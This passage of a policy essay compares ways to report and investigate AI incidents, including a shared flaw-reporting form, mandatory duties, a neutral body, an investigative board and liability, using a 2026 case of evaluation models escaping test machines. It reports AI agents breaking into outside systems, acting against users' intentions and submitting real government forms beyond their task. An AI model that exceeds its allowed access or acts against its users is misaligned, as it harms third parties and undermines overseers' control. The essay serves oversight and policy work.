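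Voluntary reporting of AI flaws is just as disorganised. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms had between seven and 53 questions, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so anyone who found a flaw in several models had to fill in a different form for each company.

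FLARE-AI is a single form for reporting AI flaws, based on consultations with 49 experts at 32 organisations. Only six of its fields are compulsory. The person reporting first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine which questions come next. If the flaw involves abuse material, the form directs the person elsewhere, because even sending the evidence may be illegal.

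The software turns the answers into a machine-readable file and uses the name of the affected model to suggest which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive the report. The reporter chooses among them, and the software sends the report to each chosen recipient by email or directly into its system. A person who found the same flaw in Claude and Gemini could warn both developers and a public database with one submission.

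FLARE-AI does not send reports to regulators in the format the law requires. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, but nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form also needs more work before it can handle faults that pass between companies in a supply chain, which a regulator would need it to do in a case like Irregular's.

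A mandatory system could borrow the idea of a shared form and add a question about how the reporter learned of the event. OpenAI and Meta both heard about their incidents from Irregular. Without that question, an agency that received reports from all three might think they had found the same fault independently.

There would be even fewer duplicate reports if a company did not have to report an incident that it knew someone else had already reported. The 1977 nuclear rule had such an exemption. An exemption for AI incidents should apply only if the earlier report covered everything the company knew, because an evaluator may know about incidents at several developers, while each developer may know only about its own.

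### Privacy and the threat to evaluators' access

Business customers would object to a cloud host sending their conversations to the government. The host's first report could usually give only the date, the model and the type of event. If the regulator needed the conversation, it could then ask the customer for it. This would work for the clinics' chatbot, where a report of "a tenfold dosing error, caught by a nurse" contains no patient's name. It would work less well for a host that cannot tell whether anything is wrong without reading the conversation.

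The privacy objection is weaker for the incidents of 2026 than for AI incidents in general. Most of the 2026 incidents happened while companies were training or testing models, when no customer was using the models. A reporting rule limited to training and testing would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and those in Irregular's tests without exposing anyone's private conversations with a chatbot.

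The threat to evaluators is harder to deal with. A law can stop a developer from suing an evaluator for making a report, but it can't easily make the developer invite that evaluator back. METR's researchers have desks at Anthropic because the company agreed to it, and it might show them less if they had to report everything serious they saw there.

If the reporting duty applied to every evaluator, a developer could not avoid it by hiring one less likely to report. It could still move its tests in-house unless the law also required outside testing. Evaluators might keep more goodwill if the developer had the first chance to report and the evaluator had to do so only if the developer had not reported within a fixed period, such as 72 hours. Irregular says it kept all its clients, which suggests that developers tolerate some bad news, but in that case a client had found the problem.

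### A neutral body that looks for patterns

Under the third proposal, companies would send reports to an organisation that would compare them. It might be a government agency or an industry-run centre like those banks use to share warnings about hackers. METR did something similar when it examined private information from four developers for its May 2026 report, but that was a single study. A permanent body could notice that three developers' incidents involved the same contractor, even if none of the three had reason to mention the contractor to the others.

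In the best-known example, from aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers and others report close calls to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and these have revealed hazards that no other source did.

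NASA runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some of those later withdrew. Low participation is especially damaging when the aim is to spot patterns. Suppose a fault affects four companies, and each one independently has a probability $p$ of belonging to the system. At least two of them must belong before anyone can compare their cases, which has a probability of

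$$1 - (1-p)^4 - 4p(1-p)^3.$$

If half of all companies belong, the chance is about 69%. At the railways' rate of 2.9%, it is only about 0.5%.

There are so few leading AI developers that all of them could perhaps join a voluntary system. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities, though the Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that it was unclear how they had put the agreement into practice. All four developers in the Irregular case were parties to it, and an open internet connection in a test could plausibly count as an exploitable flaw, but OpenAI and Meta learned of their incidents from Irregular.

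The US government also began building a channel in October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the standards agency NIST, the electronic spy agency NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. It covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break limits set by its operator. An incident counts even if no outsider is harmed, and the guidance also covers events that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. It is addressed to organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, which would include Irregular.

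An incident involving one of Anthropic's models is a good example of what such a channel might collect. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy did not load, so it found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. According to Hoefer, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, none of which the department processed. This would probably not count as a serious incident under the laws now in force. But if another developer's agent had also moved from a practice website to a real one, each company would benefit from knowing about the other's incident.

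Reports of near misses could easily overwhelm the staff who read them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. The car regulator's experience with early-warning data shows that a large collection is of little use without staff to analyse it. Sidhu and colleagues find that AI has no widely used system for monitoring near misses, and that researchers still disagree about how to distinguish a near miss from an incident. A new body would have to start with a narrow category, such as agents contacting outside systems without permission, and widen it later.

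Developers would worry about trade secrets too. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among thousands of others, but removing a company's name does little to hide its identity when only a handful of companies train the largest models. A report about "a developer whose contractor also tests three competitors" would be easy to trace. The body could address this by publishing only the lesson. Other companies could have used the advice "check that your test machines cannot load a web page" without knowing whose model had escaped.

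A central store of unfixed flaws would also attract hackers, a risk that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not keeping reports centrally, but it therefore cannot search old reports for patterns. A body that does keep them could leave out the exact commands needed to exploit a flaw and delay publication until the companies had fixed it. Such a body would still need good security, as METR's near misses with intruders in 2026 showed.

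A neutral body that keeps reports confidential is unsuitable for holding anyone to account. Wei and Heim found few systems used both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people are reluctant to volunteer mistakes to an agency that can fine them. A neutral body would therefore work better alongside a duty to report than in place of one.

### An independent board that investigates afterwards

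The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. It can demand records and question witnesses, but it does not regulate or fine airlines, and people suing for damages cannot use its conclusions as evidence. Airlines and manufacturers take part in its investigations, partly to get early access to the facts.

An equivalent board for AI could take evidence from the developer, the evaluator and the cloud host together, which matters when each has given its own account. In the Irregular case, Anthropic wrote of a "misunderstanding", while Irregular's chief executive referred to missing settings. A board could read the messages in which the two companies planned the tests and establish whether anyone knew the machines were online.

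After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR called for developers to log incidents in which agents misbehave and for outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's May report had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

METR wants investigators to establish what happened, whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together, and whether they might have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause in the model's training. To do this, they would need to run the model again in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data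 to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

The investigation at OpenAI was much smaller. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at the company's offices for a total of six days, according to a statement republished by beSpacific (2026). METR (2026) took no payment, but the investigation's scope excluded OpenAI's response to the early warnings. A board with legal powers could have examined that response without OpenAI's permission.

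A full investigation could take months, during which other companies might repeat the mistake. METR suggests publishing basic facts from a shorter inquiry first, and an AI board could also issue urgent warnings, as the transport board does. The AI board would have to recruit people who understand how models are trained, and most of them work for the companies it would investigate. Developers would also have to trust it with some of their most valuable secrets. The transport board handles confidential aircraft designs, but foreign spies are probably less interested in those than in the training methods for a leading AI model.

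A board can't obtain records that nobody kept. Kara recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve. Such a rule would be easiest to apply to training and testing. A board would also depend on journalists, or on somebody else's duty to report, to learn that an incident had happened.

### Liability and insurance without new duties

The last proposal relies on companies' wish to avoid paying for accidents. If Irregular had to compensate everyone whose systems a model entered during its tests, it would have good reason to check its internet connections. It also knows better than any regulator how to do that cheaply. An insurer covering that risk would want to inspect the tests before setting a price. American insurers began inspecting steam boilers in the nineteenth century for the same reason.

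Insurers also see claims from many companies, which helps them spot patterns. A researcher at State Farm noticed the Firestone tyre failures nearly two years before the government opened its investigation. An insurer that covered several AI evaluators might notice that one kind of test kept going wrong.

But it is unclear who would pay for a break-in by an AI agent. Fischer and Presta explain that the main American law against hacking requires intentional access to a computer, which is hard to prove when a model acted by itself. Victims could still sue for ordinary negligence, but they would have to know whom to sue, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions.

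This creates a reason for silence. Suppose a company discovers that its agent has done damage worth $D$ to a stranger who hasn't noticed, and that the stranger has a probability $q$ of finding out who did it. Owning up costs $D$, while keeping quiet costs $qD$ on average. If the law adds a fine $F$ for concealment, owning up becomes cheaper only when

$$q(D + F) > D, \quad\text{or}\quad F > \frac{1-q}{q}D.$$

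For damage of $2 million and a 10% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $18 million, but the AI Incident Reporting Act's maximum is $2 million. If the victim had a 50% chance of tracing the culprit, any fine above $2 million would be enough. Companies also care about their reputations, so the fines needed may be lower. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, and the calculation suggests that these would also make liability work better.

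Liability has little effect on near misses, which leave nobody to compensate. Lawsuits can also keep evidence from the public, because manufacturers often settle confidentially or persuade courts to seal documents. Insurers will struggle to price the risk of rare AI accidents without data from past ones. Supporters of this approach may therefore need some form of incident reporting before they can rely much on insurance.

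### The Irregular fault under each proposal

The fault in Irregular's tests shows how much difference these proposals would make. Suppose that each proposal requires any break-in by a model to be reported within 72 hours of discovery, that everyone complies, and that the companies discover the incidents when they actually did. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July 2026 and told Irregular on 27 July. Google was the last developer whose case became public, on 18 September.

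| Proposal | First to hear from the companies | Who would learn of all four developers' cases, and when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer reports; others tell it by contract | Regulator, by 27 July | Regulator, by about 2 August |
| Every party reports | Regulator, by 27 July | Regulator, by about 30 July |
| Neutral body | The body, in late July, if Anthropic or Irregular chose to report | The body, in late July if Irregular took part; otherwise only if all four developers did |
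| Independent board | The board, by 30 July, from Anthropic's public announcement | The board, probably in August; the public, in a later report |
| Liability and insurance | Irregular's insurer, perhaps in late July | Probably nobody sooner than in reality |

If only developers had to report, Irregular's contracts would give it until 30 July to tell the other three, which would then have another three days to report. The regulator could learn of Google's case nearly seven weeks before the public did, but only if Google accepted that the case was reportable. If Google read the definition narrowly, the regulator would see only three cases, as the public did in August.

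Requiring Irregular to report would remove that weakness, since one report from the contractor could cover all four developers. The rule would have to state what counts as one incident, a question Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved. Irregular argued that its cases were not separate because they had the same cause. Under a loosely worded law, it might have filed one report about a faulty test without listing the organisations the models had entered.

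None of the reporting duties would necessarily have helped those organisations, because a company can tell a regulator without telling the victims. A 72-hour deadline also would not have made Anthropic warn Irregular as soon as Anthropic stopped its own tests. That would have required a separate duty to immediately warn anyone who could stop the danger.

The proposals do even less about the period from January to July, when models were breaking out and nobody had noticed. An insurer's inspection might have found the open connection before the first test. A near-miss system might also have helped, though less directly. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, in a case unconnected with Irregular. If a neutral body had circulated a warning in June, someone at Irregular or one of its clients might have checked the test machines before Meta's model got out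 in early July. But the OpenAI leaders who handled the company's own incident on 5 July had not been told what the team saw, so an outside body might well not have been told either.
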